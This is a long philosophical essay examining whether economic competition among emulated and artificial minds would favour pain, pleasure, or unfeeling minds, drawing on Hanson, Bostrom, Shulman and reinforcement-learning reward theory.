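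A lock that made an agent stop at every alarm would be too rigid. The agent could never run on a broken leg, and because most alarms are false, it would spend much of its life stopped. A rival that could weigh its warnings against its other aims would beat it. In a competitive world, the most useful warning is probably one that an agent can overrule but rarely does.

Pain fits this description well, but so does a large penalty in a planning program, which is added to all the other factors and usually determines the choice. Dawkins may be right that humans would ignore a painless flag. People often act against what they know to be good for them, and the economist John Kay says that warning devices for people who cannot feel pain don't work well. But how much weight a warning carries depends on how the brain or program is built, and a designer could give a flag as much weight as agony has in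 us.

Pain has a further disadvantage among agents that can alter themselves. Because it is unpleasant, people look for ways to stop it without treating the cause. Nesse and Schulkin report that osteoarthritis patients who take anti-inflammatory drugs tend to damage their joints faster. An agent with access to its own code could block its pain much more thoroughly than drugs can, and would have a strong motive to do so. If the agent had a damage signal that it didn't feel, it would have less reason to tamper with it.

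### Would a strong enough flag hurt?

Someone who expects pain to return can answer that a designer who made the flag powerful enough would have recreated pain. Besides being unpleasant, pain makes us want to stop and change what we are doing, according to The Conversation's *What is pain and what is happening when we feel it*. A signal that reliably made a conscious agent want to stop would be most of the way there. Contestabile sets out a fuller list of conditions, which he takes from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger:

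- Consciousness: the being has experiences.
- A self-model: it experiences the state as its own.
- Negative valence: it doesn't want to be in the state, and feels an urgent need for change.
- Transparency: it cannot step back and regard the state as a mere representation, so the state seems undeniably real.

An agent could easily ignore a warning that it regarded as just another reading on a dial. So a designer who wanted the agent to act on the warning might have to build in something like negative valence and transparency. If the agent was already conscious and had a sense of itself, it would then meet all of Metzinger's conditions. In *Why and How Not to Build a Conscious Robot*, The Good Determinist (2026) concludes from similar reasoning that people who want to avoid creating machines that suffer should not give them the capacities that seem to come with consciousness in animals.

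Pain asymbolia, a rare condition, gives this reply some support. People who have it, usually after a brain injury, can feel and describe a pain but don't flinch or show distress. They seem to lose the urge to act along with the unpleasantness. But this may be true only of human brains, where one injury could easily disrupt both. Berridge's cocaine users are evidence against the reply, since they had a motive without a matching feeling, though pressing one button more often than another is a much weaker response than pulling a hand out of a fire.

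The reply is strongest for future humans and emulations, whose warnings would pass through a human brain or a copy of one. For minds built from scratch, it depends on whether doing the job of pain is enough to produce the feeling. An operator cannot ignore the safety beam on a factory press, yet nobody thinks the press is in pain. If designers could separate a warning from whatever is conscious in an agent, as a severed spinal cord separates a reflex from the brain, the warning could work without causing pain.

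### How bad it could get

In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) note that future technologies may allow states of mind worse than any possible with present biology. Vinding's "maximal intensities" could therefore far exceed anything an animal has felt. It is less clear whether competition would push agents that far.

Employers could keep copying whichever worker felt slightly more dread than the others, raising the level of dread until no worker had an advantage. Height could escalate in the same way among designed children. Dawkins describes this kind of race in a forest whose trees have somehow agreed to grow no taller than 10 feet. Once a mutant reaches 11 feet and takes its neighbours' light, its descendants spread until every tree is that tall.

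Trees stop growing taller when another foot would take more energy than the extra light provides, and dread has drawbacks too. Nesse and Schulkin quote Darwin's remark that suffering is well suited to guarding a creature against sudden danger, but if it lasts, it "causes depression and lessens the power of action". This makes lasting misery the least plausible part of Vinding's prediction. Short bursts of extreme pain are more plausible when a great deal depends on one action, and the smoke-detector principle implies that they would be frequent. But Darwin was describing a limit in existing animals, and a designer who learned to keep the urgency of pain without the exhaustion that follows could remove it.

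## How emulated workers would feel in a subsistence economy

An employer could copy a productive emulation thousands of times in an afternoon, so any mood that made workers more productive could spread quickly. The economist Robin Hanson set out the basic argument about this kind of competition in "If Uploads Come First" (Extropy, 1994) and developed it in great detail in his book *The Age of Em* (2016). He predicts that most emulations will be very poor, which follows from fairly simple economics. He also predicts that they will be glad to exist anyway, which is much harder to establish.

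### Why wages would fall

Human populations grow slowly, partly because children take so long to raise and train. A copy of a trained lawyer can start work at once, so the number of emulations could grow much faster than the economy. If the population doubles every $T_N$ days and total output doubles every $T_Y$ days, income per head after $t$ days is

$$y_t = y_0 \times 2^{\,t/T_Y \,-\, t/T_N}.$$

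Income per head falls whenever $T_N$ is shorter than $T_Y$. Suppose the number of copies doubles every week and output doubles every 30 days, about the rate Hanson assumes in his book. After 30 days output has doubled, but 19.5 times as many emulations have to share it, so each has about a tenth of its original income. If each emulation's income started at 100 times its running costs, it would fall to the level of those costs after 61 days. From then on their numbers could grow only as fast as output, because any copies beyond that could not pay for their hardware.

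The economist Bryan Caplan, reviewing the book for Econlib (2016), dismisses monthly doubling and says he would be amazed if emulations doubled the world's annual growth rate. But slower growth would make emulations poorer. If output in the example did not grow at all, income per head would fall nearly twentyfold in the same month.

Factories might also fail to build computers fast enough for weekly doubling, but Shulman (2010) explains in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* why wages would fall anyway. As long as an emulation earns more than the rent on its hardware, somebody can profit by making another copy. The extra copies push wages down and rents up until the two are equal.

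Hanson illustrates the process with a contract lawyer who doesn't care whether the world contains more people like her, but who agrees to be copied if she expects the copy to find life worth living. A lender pays for the copy's hardware, and the copy repays the loan from its wages. If wages are still high enough, she agrees again. A few lawyers like her, provided they are too many to collude, will push wages down to the lowest that any of them accepts. A large share of contract lawyers will then be copies of that one person, and many of the original lawyers will have lost their jobs. Rare skill doesn't protect workers from this, because the most skilled emulations can be as plentiful as any others, as Hanson points out in a passage of *The Age of Em* that Caplan quotes on Econlib.

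Caplan is more cheerful about a crowded future for biological humans. In *Good News About Subsistence*, he argues that even if children became so expensive that the average person could support only two, anyone willing to have one fewer could buy an enormous amount of fun instead. An emulation would gain less by choosing not to copy itself, because copies of other people would still compete for its job. It would need property to stay comfortable. Hanson expects biological humans to live well on their investments, since they would own everything at the start. The great majority of minds would live on wages and be poor.

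It is less clear how poor they would be. A 2016 review of Hanson's *The Age of Em* on the blog Bayesian Investor raises the question of whether wages would settle 50% or 1% above subsistence, and suggests that Hanson hints at 50%. At 50%, an emulation could spend a third of its income on things other than staying in existence, while at 1% it would have almost nothing to spare. Limits on copying could keep wages even higher if anyone could enforce them.

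### Hanson's contented workaholics

Falling wages would also change who the emulations were. In 1994, Hanson predicted that the population would soon consist of copies of a few capable people who "value life even when life is hard". Investors would speed this up by looking for such people, who would be the most likely to repay loans.

He did not expect emulations to become as poor as possible. A lineage that copied itself recklessly would run out of money, so selection would favour the values that brought the highest return in the long run. Leisure would survive if it paid for itself, and only "frills" would disappear. By the same reasoning, selection would remove misery that made emulations work badly, but the argument doesn't rule out misery that left their work unharmed or improved it.

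Hanson's later account, in the *Introduction* and opening chapters of *The Age of Em*, is much more optimistic. Most emulations in it are copies of the thousand or so humans best suited to the available jobs. They are workaholics who love their work and are as able and driven as Olympic medallists or heads of state. They work at least half their waking hours, in beautiful virtual surroundings without intense hunger, cold, illness or pain. Hanson expects them to be happier and less neurotic than people today. If a worker becomes depressed, its colleagues may revert to a version saved before the depression began. In an earlier blog post, Hanson had conceded that emulations might need hunger, pain and deep frustration, because such feelings are useful.

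People who love a job plausibly do it well, but employers would select for output, not for love of the job. Someone might work 80 hours a week because nothing else is as interesting, or because stopping would leave them alone with their thoughts. Hanson has asked his critics whether the workaholics they know have lives worth even a tenth as much as a typical human life. Most surely do, but today's workaholics chose their work and can stop.

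Some of the happiness in *The Age of Em* also depends on memory. Hanson says most emulations will remember plenty of recent leisure, even though most will be hard at work. *Book Review* (Alexander, 2016) describes how an employer could arrange this. One emulation takes every day off. Each morning the employer makes a thousand copies of it, works them for 24 hours and then deletes them. Every copy remembers always being on holiday, but at any moment 99.9% of the emulations are working.

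A remembered holiday improves hedonic tone only if it makes the present feel better. Suppose an emulation takes a holiday that feels like +10, and a thousand copies who remember it then do work that feels like −1. The average across the holidaymaker and the copies is about −0.99, although each would describe its life so far as delightful. If the memory cheers the copies enough to raise work to +1, the average is just above +1. Hanson may be right that it would, but the number of holidays that emulations remember doesn't show this.

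Short lives could remove some of the ordinary unpleasantness of work. Hanson expects most emulations at any time to be "spurs", copies that split off for a task of a few hours and then end or retire to a very slow speed. According to figures Alexander quotes from Hanson, mental performance falls by about 0.1% a minute during work and recovers by about 1% a minute during rest. Hanson infers that many tasks will take about an hour. An employer could start every task with a new copy of the same well-rested emulation, so hardly any emulation would work while exhausted.

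Hanson thinks emulations would not be horrified to learn that they had an hour left to live, as most people today would be. In *Ems Like Alters?*, he argues that when lives are easy to create, losing one matters little, and that emulations will adopt whatever attitude to death most helps the productivity of their "clan", the group of copies descended from one human. In 1994 he compared losing a copy to being too drunk to remember a party.

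A clan with a million copies loses very little when one of them ends, so the terror of death that protects animals would only waste working time, and selection would weaken it. Competition would then remove one cause of suffering, though a copy that doesn't mind ending may still suffer while it is running.

### Wanting to live is not enjoying it

Hanson thinks these lives would be worth living, largely because the emulations would think so. He wrote in 1994 that their falling income would not be bad from their own point of view, because they would have chosen many poorer copies over one richer one, much as parents choose the expense of children over a life of leisure.

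The researcher Stuart Armstrong, who has argued with Hanson about this online, is not reassured, because selection favours emulations that want to go on living and working, and someone can want to go on living while miserable. If the wish to live becomes common because emulations without it have stopped making copies, it is very weak evidence about how life feels to those who have it.

In their exchange, Hanson suggested that Armstrong must think most animals and most people in history would have been better off not existing. Armstrong answered that he would rather have better lives than more lives. He said he would happily accept descendants unlike himself in almost every respect if that avoided a Malthusian world full of death and possibly pain. Hanson replied elsewhere in the discussion that a great deal of death need not involve much terror, and that he liked the idea of adding trillions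 of lives about as good as ours to the humans who would exist anyway.

This is partly a disagreement about whether more lives can make up for worse ones. But Hanson's calculation also depends on the trillions of lives being about as good as ours, and Armstrong's objection gives reason to doubt that. One participant in the discussion said that if someone is alive, that is evidence that they find life worth living. Another replied that they knew several people who thought their own lives were not worth living but carried on to make the world better.

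Evidence from Berridge's rats and cocaine users shows that wanting and liking can separate in a brain. Because an emulation would run a copy of a brain, an employer could, in principle, strengthen its desire to work without changing how much it enjoys working.

It is uncertain how far motivation can be separated from pleasure. The experiments tested particular rewards over short periods, not decades of skilled work. Depressed people usually lose motivation along with pleasure, which suggests that the two are hard to separate for long in an unmodified brain. But a partial separation would be enough for Armstrong's objection, which requires only a population whose will to live has grown stronger than its enjoyment would justify.

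A copy also has to do work that a different emulation agreed to. In *Superintelligence 18*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, one participant pointed out that an egoist who didn't identify with their copies might agree to almost anything on the copies' behalf. Hanson says in his book that emulations will remember having agreed to their purpose and will feel grateful to exist, but they might instead regret having agreed.

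People who hate a job normally learn not to take it again. When a spur ends after its task, its memories are lost. The original could therefore agree to the same job every morning for a century without ever discovering that the work was awful. Before its spurs ended, a careful clan would ask them how they felt, but this would take working time, and the clan would have to care about the answer.

Writing about digital minds in general, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) warn in the abstract of *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that many moral intuitions depend on assumptions about human nature that such minds need not satisfy. One of these intuitions seems to be the belief that people who want to live must have lives worth living. Although this belief is a reasonable guide to people whom nobody selected for wanting to live, it is a poor guide to minds that exist because someone selected them for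 that desire.

### Which mood would get the most work done?

Hanson mostly reasons from the temperaments of existing people. Bostrom (2014) argues in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a passage from *Superintelligence*, that this could mislead us, because how good or bad an emulation feels would be easy to adjust with the software equivalent of drugs or neurosurgery. Imagining ourselves in its place would tell us little, since it might feel wonderful in a bare grey room or wretched in a palace. In the economy Bostrom considers, the owners of capital would choose whichever mood brought the highest return.

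Human happiness gives a little guidance. Bostrom cites surveys in which people rate their happiness at 3.1 on average, on a scale from 1 to 4. Surveys of how often people have recently felt good or bad give a similar result, 0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1. If moderate happiness has served people well in most times and places, it might serve emulations well too. But moods that suited hunter-gatherers on the savanna may not suit emulations with modified minds who work in virtual offices.

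Bostrom also suggests that cheerfulness may have evolved partly because it advertised that a person was healthy, well liked and confident about the future, which would have made them more popular. If so, people may be more cheerful than their work requires, and an employer who didn't need the advertisement could do without the extra cheerfulness.

Bostrom's pessimistic case is that happy workers might burn more energy or have unwanted flights of fancy, while "a sullen or anxious fixation" on avoiding mistakes might get the most done in most jobs. He asks the reader to imagine running flat out on a steep treadmill, knowing that the next break, which will also be death, is 49 years away. His optimistic case is that the most productive state is "joyful eagerness". Emulations would then enjoy their work, free of illness and injury, in mountaintop palaces that cost very little to simulate, and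 their world could be close to paradise. He insists that we do not know which of these would happen.

Some emulated workers could feel dread while others felt delight, because an owner who could adjust moods would have no reason to choose the same one for every job. Dread might help a worker check a reactor design for errors, while delight might help the worker who had to invent it. The average mood would then depend on what work the economy needed done.

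Copies that last only an hour strengthen the pessimistic case. The best reason to doubt that competition would produce lasting misery was Darwin's point that long suffering wears a creature down. An employer could get round this limit without redesigning the brain, by frightening a fresh copy, using the hour of intense concentration that followed, deleting the copy before it wore out and starting again with another. Some emulation would be suffering in every hour, even though none would suffer for long. The same method would work with enthusiasm, which also fades, so short lives would increase the use of whichever extreme was more productive.

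Hanson thinks employers would seldom use pain on emulated workers. In a passage Caplan quotes, Hanson says that employers often punished workers with pain in the distant past but hardly ever do now, which suggests that pain motivates people poorly in advanced jobs. Caplan replies that employers rarely use pain now because free workers would quit. He says that Stalinist Russia and Nazi Germany used it freely on slave labourers, and that Stalin's nuclear scientists feared execution if they were slow to produce a bomb.

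Caplan's example shows that frightened people can do highly skilled work, but not that they do it better than willing people. Scientists in the United States built a bomb first without facing execution for delay. Caplan also thinks employers would copy the most docile people they could find, humble workaholics who never complain. Such workers would hardly need the threats he describes.

His point about quitting is stronger. Hanson says in the *Superintelligence 18* discussion that having a low wage is nothing like being a slave, and that poor emulations need feel no pain, hunger or cold unless they want to. But in a subsistence economy, a worker who quits can't pay for its hardware for long. It has to find another job, retire to a slow speed or stop running. An emulation that doesn't mind ending can choose to stop, so its employer would have to offer it a tolerable life to keep it. Emulations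 lose that protection if selection has made them cling to life however hard it gets. Stolen copies would have no protection, and Hanson warned in 1994 that pirates might torture millions of them into working.

Alexander worries that employers could give their workers a precisely targeted stimulant to stop their minds from wandering, and could also control the reward centres of their brains. The workers would then neither have nor want any thought unrelated to the task. This might not hurt them, but he considers it a more abject condition than slavery. He concedes that if employers used the reward centres generously, the world would at least contain a great deal of pleasure. However, employers may want to give workers only as much pleasure as the work requires.

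### When groups of copies compete

Shulman argues that the winners of this competition might be groups of copies rather than individuals. He uses the term "superorganism" for a group whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for its aims, like insects in a colony or cells in a body.

Members' willingness to be deleted is valuable because it lets the group delete any of them whenever another could make better use of the hardware. Individuals who cared mainly about their own survival would try to escape. A superorganism could save the state of a member at peak performance, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman estimates that this could multiply output several times for tasks that take less than an hour.

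At subsistence, even a much smaller advantage would be enough to displace ordinary emulations. Suppose the hardware for one emulation rents for 100 credits a day and an ordinary emulation earns exactly 100. A superorganism that gets 20% more work from the same hardware earns 120, so it can offer 119 in rent and still make a profit. The rent rises, and ordinary emulations can no longer afford to run.

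Some people may already have the necessary attitudes. Shulman cites a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives. Shulman notes that the survey did not ask about copies living side by side, but people who think the person survives may dread deletion less. Others might regard deletion as death and accept it anyway, as soldiers accept the risk of dying for their country.

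Shulman says little about how the members would feel, but if his argument is right, they would probably face deletion calmly, as Hanson's spurs do. They would also be less likely to object to other hardships, since someone prepared to die for the group may be prepared to suffer for it. The members' consent is therefore even weaker evidence of a pleasant life than the consent of Hanson's lawyer.

The experiments are the most worrying part. A superorganism could train thousands or millions of copies in different ways, or alter their brain software, then build the next generation from whichever copy performed best. Shulman expects most of the software changes to leave emulations cognitively impaired or mentally ill. If one change in a thousand were an improvement, 999 damaged minds would have existed, at least briefly, for each better worker. The better worker might be very happy, and a billion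 copies of it might outweigh the harm done in the trials. But in an economy where every group had to keep improving, the trials would continue indefinitely.

A superorganism's members share the same aims, so unlike separate emulations, they could agree to limit how many copies of their best workers they offer, keeping those workers' wages above the cost of running them. The superorganism could spend the difference on improving its members' lives, but Shulman expects it to fund further experiments or other projects. A group that spent its profits on comfort would risk falling behind one that spent them on research, so spending on comfort would be safest where it also improved the members' work.

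### Parents and owners

Pearce's parents and Bostrom's owners both decide how a new mind will feel. Suppose the chooser picks the hedonic tone $h$ that makes

$$V(h) = P(h) + w\,h$$

as large as possible. Here $P(h)$ is the value of what the mind produces, and $w$ is how much the chooser would give up to make it feel one point better. A loving parent has a large $w$. An owner who cares only about returns has a $w$ of zero. If the most productive mood is a happy one, both choose happiness.

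An employer who values workers' feelings as well as output may choose differently from one who values only output when the less happy worker produces more. Suppose an anxious worker produces 103 credits a day and a contented one produces 100 but feels 40 points better. If the employer values each point at $w$ credits, it should prefer the contented worker when $40w$ is more than 3, or $w$ is above 0.075. Most parents would give up 3% of a child's earnings to spare the child a life of anxiety, and a decent employer might accept a similar loss of output for a worker.

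But the employer has to stay in business. If a worker's hardware and other costs come to 101 credits a day, the kind employer loses one credit on every contented worker, while a ruthless rival makes two on every anxious one. A rich society can absorb such losses, as parents do when they put a child's happiness ahead of its career. In a Malthusian economy, the kind employer runs out of money. If the two moods were equally productive, though, even an owner who cared only slightly about the worker would choose contentment.

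Owners would also know more than parents about how mood affects performance. A parent chooses once for each child and waits decades to see the result. An owner could give the same task to a thousand copies of one worker, each in a different mood, and compare the results the same day. A parent who wrongly believed that anxious children succeed might make a few children anxious, but an owner would test that belief and apply the result to millions of workers.

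An emulation choosing for its own copies would fall somewhere between the two, since it could be kind to them only while they earned their rent. Bostrom thinks more advanced machines might not need pleasure or pain as motivation. If so, an owner who cared only about output would have no reason to preserve either.

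## The case that competition would remove pleasure and pain alike

Ten years before he wrote about the moods of emulated workers, Nick Bostrom worried that feeling might disappear altogether. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) argues that evolution may not go on producing good things just because it has produced minds and culture. Past progress may have been luck. Even if life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it arose, any creatures able to study their own history would live on one of the others and find a long record of success. Even if the rise of minds was nearly inevitable, the trend could still reverse. Bostrom describes two ways this might happen, without claiming that either will.

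### Two ways to lose what matters

In the first scenario, people upload themselves and make many copies. Engineers then learn to isolate parts of an uploaded mind, such as its skill with arithmetic or language, and connect them to parts of other minds. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners, so they earn more and the standard spreads. Uploads have less and less reason to do their own thinking. An upload rents arithmetic for its accounts, hires a language module to put its thoughts into words, and finally lets an "executive-module" read its goals and run its affairs. More efficient rivals gradually displace uploads who prefer to do these things themselves. The economy may end up richer and cleverer than any before it, but Bostrom fears that its members could be no more conscious than a corporation is. In *Superintelligence* he called such a world "a Disneyland with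 no children", a phrase that Scott Alexander quotes in Slate Star Codex's *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014).

This outcome could occur even if no upload wants it, because an upload that values its own experience will stop outsourcing at some point, and one that doesn't will go further and underbid it. But the scenario requires interchangeable modules, and Bostrom admits that minds may not divide neatly into them. If a mathematics module works well only with a language module tailored to it, the most efficient package may be about as large as a human mind. Firms keep some work in-house for a similar reason, because finding and supervising a supplier can cost more than the supplier saves. Bostrom replies that this size may be best only for human brains, which can't copy their parts or exchange data at high speed.

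Even if he is right, a world without human-sized minds could still contain feeling. A colony of modules might be conscious, or some of the modules might be. He needs to show that such strange minds would be unconscious, which takes a further argument about what consciousness does.

In the second scenario, the workers stay conscious but lose everything people enjoy for its own sake, such as love, jokes, games, art and dancing. The fittest way to live might be non-stop drudgery "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Bostrom calls agents that keep both consciousness and such pursuits eudaemonic. In both scenarios, they lose to agents that have given up one or both.

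Neither scenario requires pain to return. Nobody suffers in the fully unconscious economy. The drudges in the second scenario might be miserable, but Bostrom's complaint would stand even if they felt fine. If an engineer made them perfectly content to work on the eighth decimal, someone who cared only about how good or bad they felt would have no objection, but Bostrom would still consider their world badly impoverished. The second scenario therefore removes the usual occasions for pleasure, but not necessarily pleasure itself.

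### Why fun might not last

Bostrom argues that the fun people have today doesn't show that competition allows fun, because human desires are out of evolutionary equilibrium, meaning that they no longer suit the conditions people live in. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, but hardly any men do. Our ancestors didn't need a desire for offspring in the abstract, because wanting sex and caring for children were enough.

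If technology and society stopped changing, he expects that selection would close the gap, perhaps by giving people a direct desire to reproduce or a strong aversion to birth control. Culture might close it faster. He cites 1953 research on the Hutterites, a religious sect opposed to birth control, whose women had nine children on average. Uploads could close it even faster because they can copy themselves quickly. The leisure people have now is therefore weak evidence of what would survive lasting competition.

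This doesn't explain why people dance or tell jokes, because our Pleistocene ancestors did similar things. Many biologists explain such behaviour as a display that is hard to fake. A peacock's tail is a handicap that only a healthy peacock can survive with, so peahens can rely on it as a sign of health. If future minds also needed to advertise their qualities, play, and perhaps consciousness, might survive as a way to do so.

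Bostrom doubts this because an auditor could inspect a mind directly, much as lenders already prefer bank statements to Rolex watches as evidence of wealth. Suppose, with invented figures, that a good job is worth 20 credits to whoever gets it, and that an elaborate performance costs an able worker 10 credits and a less able one 30. Only able workers will perform, so an employer can treat the performance as proof of ability. If an auditor then offers to certify ability for 1 credit, an able worker gains 19 credits by paying for the audit instead of 10 by performing, so the performances stop.

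He adds that many animal displays serve to attract mates, and uploads would not need mates to reproduce. Some displays would also be no great loss, such as the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl people, at which rival chiefs publicly destroyed vast amounts of wealth.

Audits probably wouldn't replace every display, since auditors can be corrupt and minds may refuse inspection. But the remaining displays would do little to preserve feeling, because audiences respond to the performance. If an unfeeling module could sing as movingly as a conscious singer for less money, it would get the work.

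Alexander goes further than Bostrom. In the Slate Star Codex post, he is fairly sure that harsh competition among minds that can edit themselves and each other must remove everything that isn't maximally productive. That is too strong, because a trait that doesn't reduce productivity can survive any amount of competition. Love and hobbies plainly take time, but it is much harder to say how feeling pleasure or pain would make a mind less productive.

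### Motivation without pleasure or pain

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that pleasure and pain might vanish because they are an inferior way to motivate a complex artificial agent. A more advanced agent might use an explicit utility function, a rule that assigns a number $U(o)$ to each possible outcome $o$. For every available action $a$, the agent would calculate

$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o),$$

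where $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability of the outcome if it takes that action, and then choose the action with the highest total. Imagine a delivery robot that assigns 10 to an intact parcel and −20 to a broken one. A route that breaks 10% of parcels scores 7, and a smoother route that breaks 2% scores 9.4, so the robot takes the smoother route. Nothing in this calculation has to feel like hope or dread.

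Animals can't work this way, according to *The value of consciousness* (Moncoucy, Dołęga and colleagues, 2025), because no animal can calculate its own fitness, which depends on facts it has no access to, such as the size of the next generation's gene pool. Moncoucy and colleagues argue that feelings evolved as a rough guide to fitness instead. Sugar, for example, tastes good because it supplied energy to ancestors who often lacked it.

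A software agent might not need feelings as a guide to fitness. If its owner copies it whenever it earns more than its running costs, its fitness is roughly its profit, which it can read from an account. Feelings can also mislead, because animals come to pursue them for their own sake. People overeat sugar and jump off cliffs with parachutes for the thrill. Moncoucy and colleagues see this as partial freedom from evolution, but in a subsistence economy, an agent that spent its income on thrills would lose to one that didn't.

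An account balance only shows how an agent has done so far, though. Agents can't work out every consequence of every action, so they would still need quick estimates, learned from experience, of whether things were going well. Such estimates resemble pleasure and pain more closely than the robot's calculation does. Bostrom says only that a better system might have no exact functional counterpart to pleasure and pain, and agents might still feel an inexact one.

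### Pure replicators

Andrés Gómez-Emilsson (2016) describes a similar threat in *Wireheading Done Right*. He defines a pure replicator as an intelligence that is indifferent to how good or bad experiences feel, whether its own or anyone else's, and devotes all its effort to surviving and reproducing. A pure replicator can be conscious. Gómez-Emilsson suggests that a colleague who takes the stimulant modafinil to maximise their income may already be turning into one. He writes that in a sufficiently competitive economy, smiling would disappear if it used up calories and attention without making anyone more productive.

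*The Universal Plot* (2017) asks how much pleasure and pain the most efficient system for a given task would contain. A pure replicator choosing between systems would consider only efficiency, so it would outcompete altruistic rivals unless altruism helped those rivals reproduce.

Bostrom could accept all of this, but Gómez-Emilsson starts from different premises about feeling. He assumes that how good an experience feels is a real, measurable property of it, and that expected pleasure and pain motivate people even when they think something else does. He also takes seriously David Pearce's idea that the brain uses the quantum unity of conscious states to compute, though he grants it looks very unlikely. If experience is useful, replicators that care nothing about it will still use it, as a farmer can use horses without caring about them. They might need no consciousness at all, only gradients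 of pleasure, or only gradients of pain, an outcome he calls "Hell". He thinks it much more likely that pleasure and pain would each be useful for some tasks.

His premises are not fully consistent. If expected pleasure and pain motivate conscious agents, then no conscious agent is wholly indifferent to its own feelings, and the colleague on modafinil is not a pure replicator. The idea works better for an intelligence that builds other minds to do its work. The builder need not feel anything, and its workers could be in bliss or agony.

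### Does feeling cost anything?

Natural selection acts only on outward effects, as Fitch, Allen and Roskies point out in *The evolutionary functions of consciousness* (2025). It would therefore remove useless feeling only if agents without it saved something, such as energy, time or money.

In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Sotala expects minds to shed whatever they no longer need. He compares them to fish that lose their sight in dark caves, and to Spiegelman's RNA, which lost most of its length once it only needed to be copied. But a fish can stop growing eyes without damaging its gills, and consciousness might be harder to remove separately. It might be more like the redness of blood, which does nothing for us but comes with haemoglobin, the molecule that carries our oxygen. Selection for oxygen transport therefore keeps our blood red, while an octopus has blue blood because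 it uses a different molecule. Consciousness could likewise survive as a by-product as long as agents kept the mechanism that produces it, and disappear if designers replaced it with another that did the same job.

Nobody knows whether intelligence and consciousness are linked in this way. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) notes that they seem broadly correlated across animals, but leaves open whether the same architecture produces both or evolution happened to put them in the same creatures. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) explores a deeper connection. One leading theory ties consciousness to attention, working memory and the sharing of information between parts of the brain, all of which a clever agent plausibly needs. If sharing information in the right way is enough to make a system conscious, then any competitor that has to share information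 internally in that way will be conscious without using extra resources.

*On the independence between phenomenal consciousness and computational intelligence* (2022) argues that the two are probably independent, partly because machine learning has solved problems that people couldn't, such as protein folding. This is evidence only if the machines aren't conscious, and the paper also says that science can't currently measure consciousness. It also isn't safe to assume by default that consciousness is a by-product of some useful trait. *Consciousness at sea* explains that anyone who proposes a by-product has to show in detail how it depends on the useful trait, and nobody has done this for consciousness.

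Blindsight shows that some skilled behaviour can go on without normal experience. People with damage to the visual cortex may deny seeing an object and yet respond to it correctly. Fitch and colleagues describe a monkey, Helen, who could still navigate by sight remarkably well after losing her visual cortex. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, who studied Helen, thinks most animal species rely entirely on this kind of processing (*Phenomenal consciousness*, 2025). If so, unfeeling animals have competed successfully for hundreds of millions of years. But he also thinks feeling brought crucial benefits to the animals that have it.

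Moncoucy and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that people can learn from a cue which action brings a reward only if they are aware of the cue. They accept that an unconscious system could in principle do everything they attribute to feeling, but say this would have required a different evolutionary history. Minds that engineers built from scratch would have a different history, so the evidence that feeling is useful applies best to humans and close copies of human brains. Bostrom expects competition to make emulations less and less like brains, and each change would weaken the reason to think they still felt anything.

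### An empty world or a painful one

Bostrom would consider the loss of eudaemonic agents a catastrophe even if a few survived, because their competitors would use up matter and sunlight that could have supported worthwhile lives. The survivors might keep their property and their numbers while their share of the world shrank towards nothing.

Someone who judges a world by its total pleasure minus its total pain would score an unfeeling world at zero, below any world with more pleasure than pain and above any with more pain than pleasure. Someone who gives priority to preventing suffering might prefer the unfeeling world even to a mostly happy one in which some people were in agony. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom says an "escape hatch" into oblivion could be desirable in case life sank permanently to a level worse than annihilation.

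If emulations came first and were miserable, there could be an enormous amount of suffering before the last conscious worker disappeared and the world became unfeeling. It might not stay unfeeling. Alexander, in a part of the Slate Star Codex post that he labels "total crackpottery", imagines patterns in a perfectly efficient economy that begin to copy themselves, evolve and eventually think. Evolution would then start again with no designer, and it could produce pain a second time.

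### Where the four predictions part

Whether future minds would be happy, driven by pain, attached to life regardless of how it feels, or unfeeling depends on several narrower questions:

- Can an agent be guided by better and worse without ever feeling bad? Pearce's gradients of bliss require it.
- Is pain cheaper than pleasure? If an unfelt signal were cheaper than either feeling, both could disappear.
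- How do people fare if they feel no pain or are unusually cheerful? Their lives are the nearest thing to a test of whether suffering protects people, and of whether drive and enjoyment go together.
- Would companies competing to build better AI systems give them a capacity to suffer, on purpose or by accident? These systems need not inherit the motives of an animal brain.
- Could a population with a hedonic floor resist invasion by a rare type without one?
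- Could anyone stop or steer the competition? Bostrom thinks this would take a singleton, and all four predictions concern what happens without one.

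## Whether an agent can be guided by better and worse without feeling bad

Pearce's gradients of bliss require that an agent can be guided by differences in feeling, even within what he calls "a narrow compass of pleasure gradients" in BLTC's talk. Reinforcement learning, the part of computer science that studies agents that learn from rewards, offers a way to test this. A version of the claim is provably true for some agents but false for others, including some that resemble Hanson's short-lived workers.

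A reinforcement-learning agent acts in steps. At each step it observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the agent learns by trial and error which policy brings the most reward in the long run. Most designs count later rewards for less. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 9 if it arrives one step later and 8.1 if it arrives two steps later. The value of a policy is the expected discounted total:

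$$V = r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots$$

The reward is a number in a program, and it can guide an agent that feels nothing. Treating it as a stand-in for hedonic tone is a doubtful assumption, but it makes Pearce's claim precise enough to prove or refute.

### Raising every reward by the same amount

Suppose a designer adds a constant $c$ to every reward in a task that never ends. Every policy then gains

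$$c+\gamma c+\gamma^2 c+\dots=\frac{c}{1-\gamma}.$$

Every policy gains the same amount, so the best policy is still the best. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $c = 100$, two policies worth 50 and 40 become worth 1,050 and 1,040. *Relative Value Learning* (2026) includes a short proof of the same result for single actions. The constant raises the value of every situation equally, so each action keeps the same advantage over its alternatives.

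A common training exercise is to balance a pole on a moving cart. The designer can use only positive rewards, giving the agent 1 point for every step the pole stays up, or only negative ones, deducting 1 point whenever it falls. Under either scheme, the agent does best by keeping the pole up for as long as possible.

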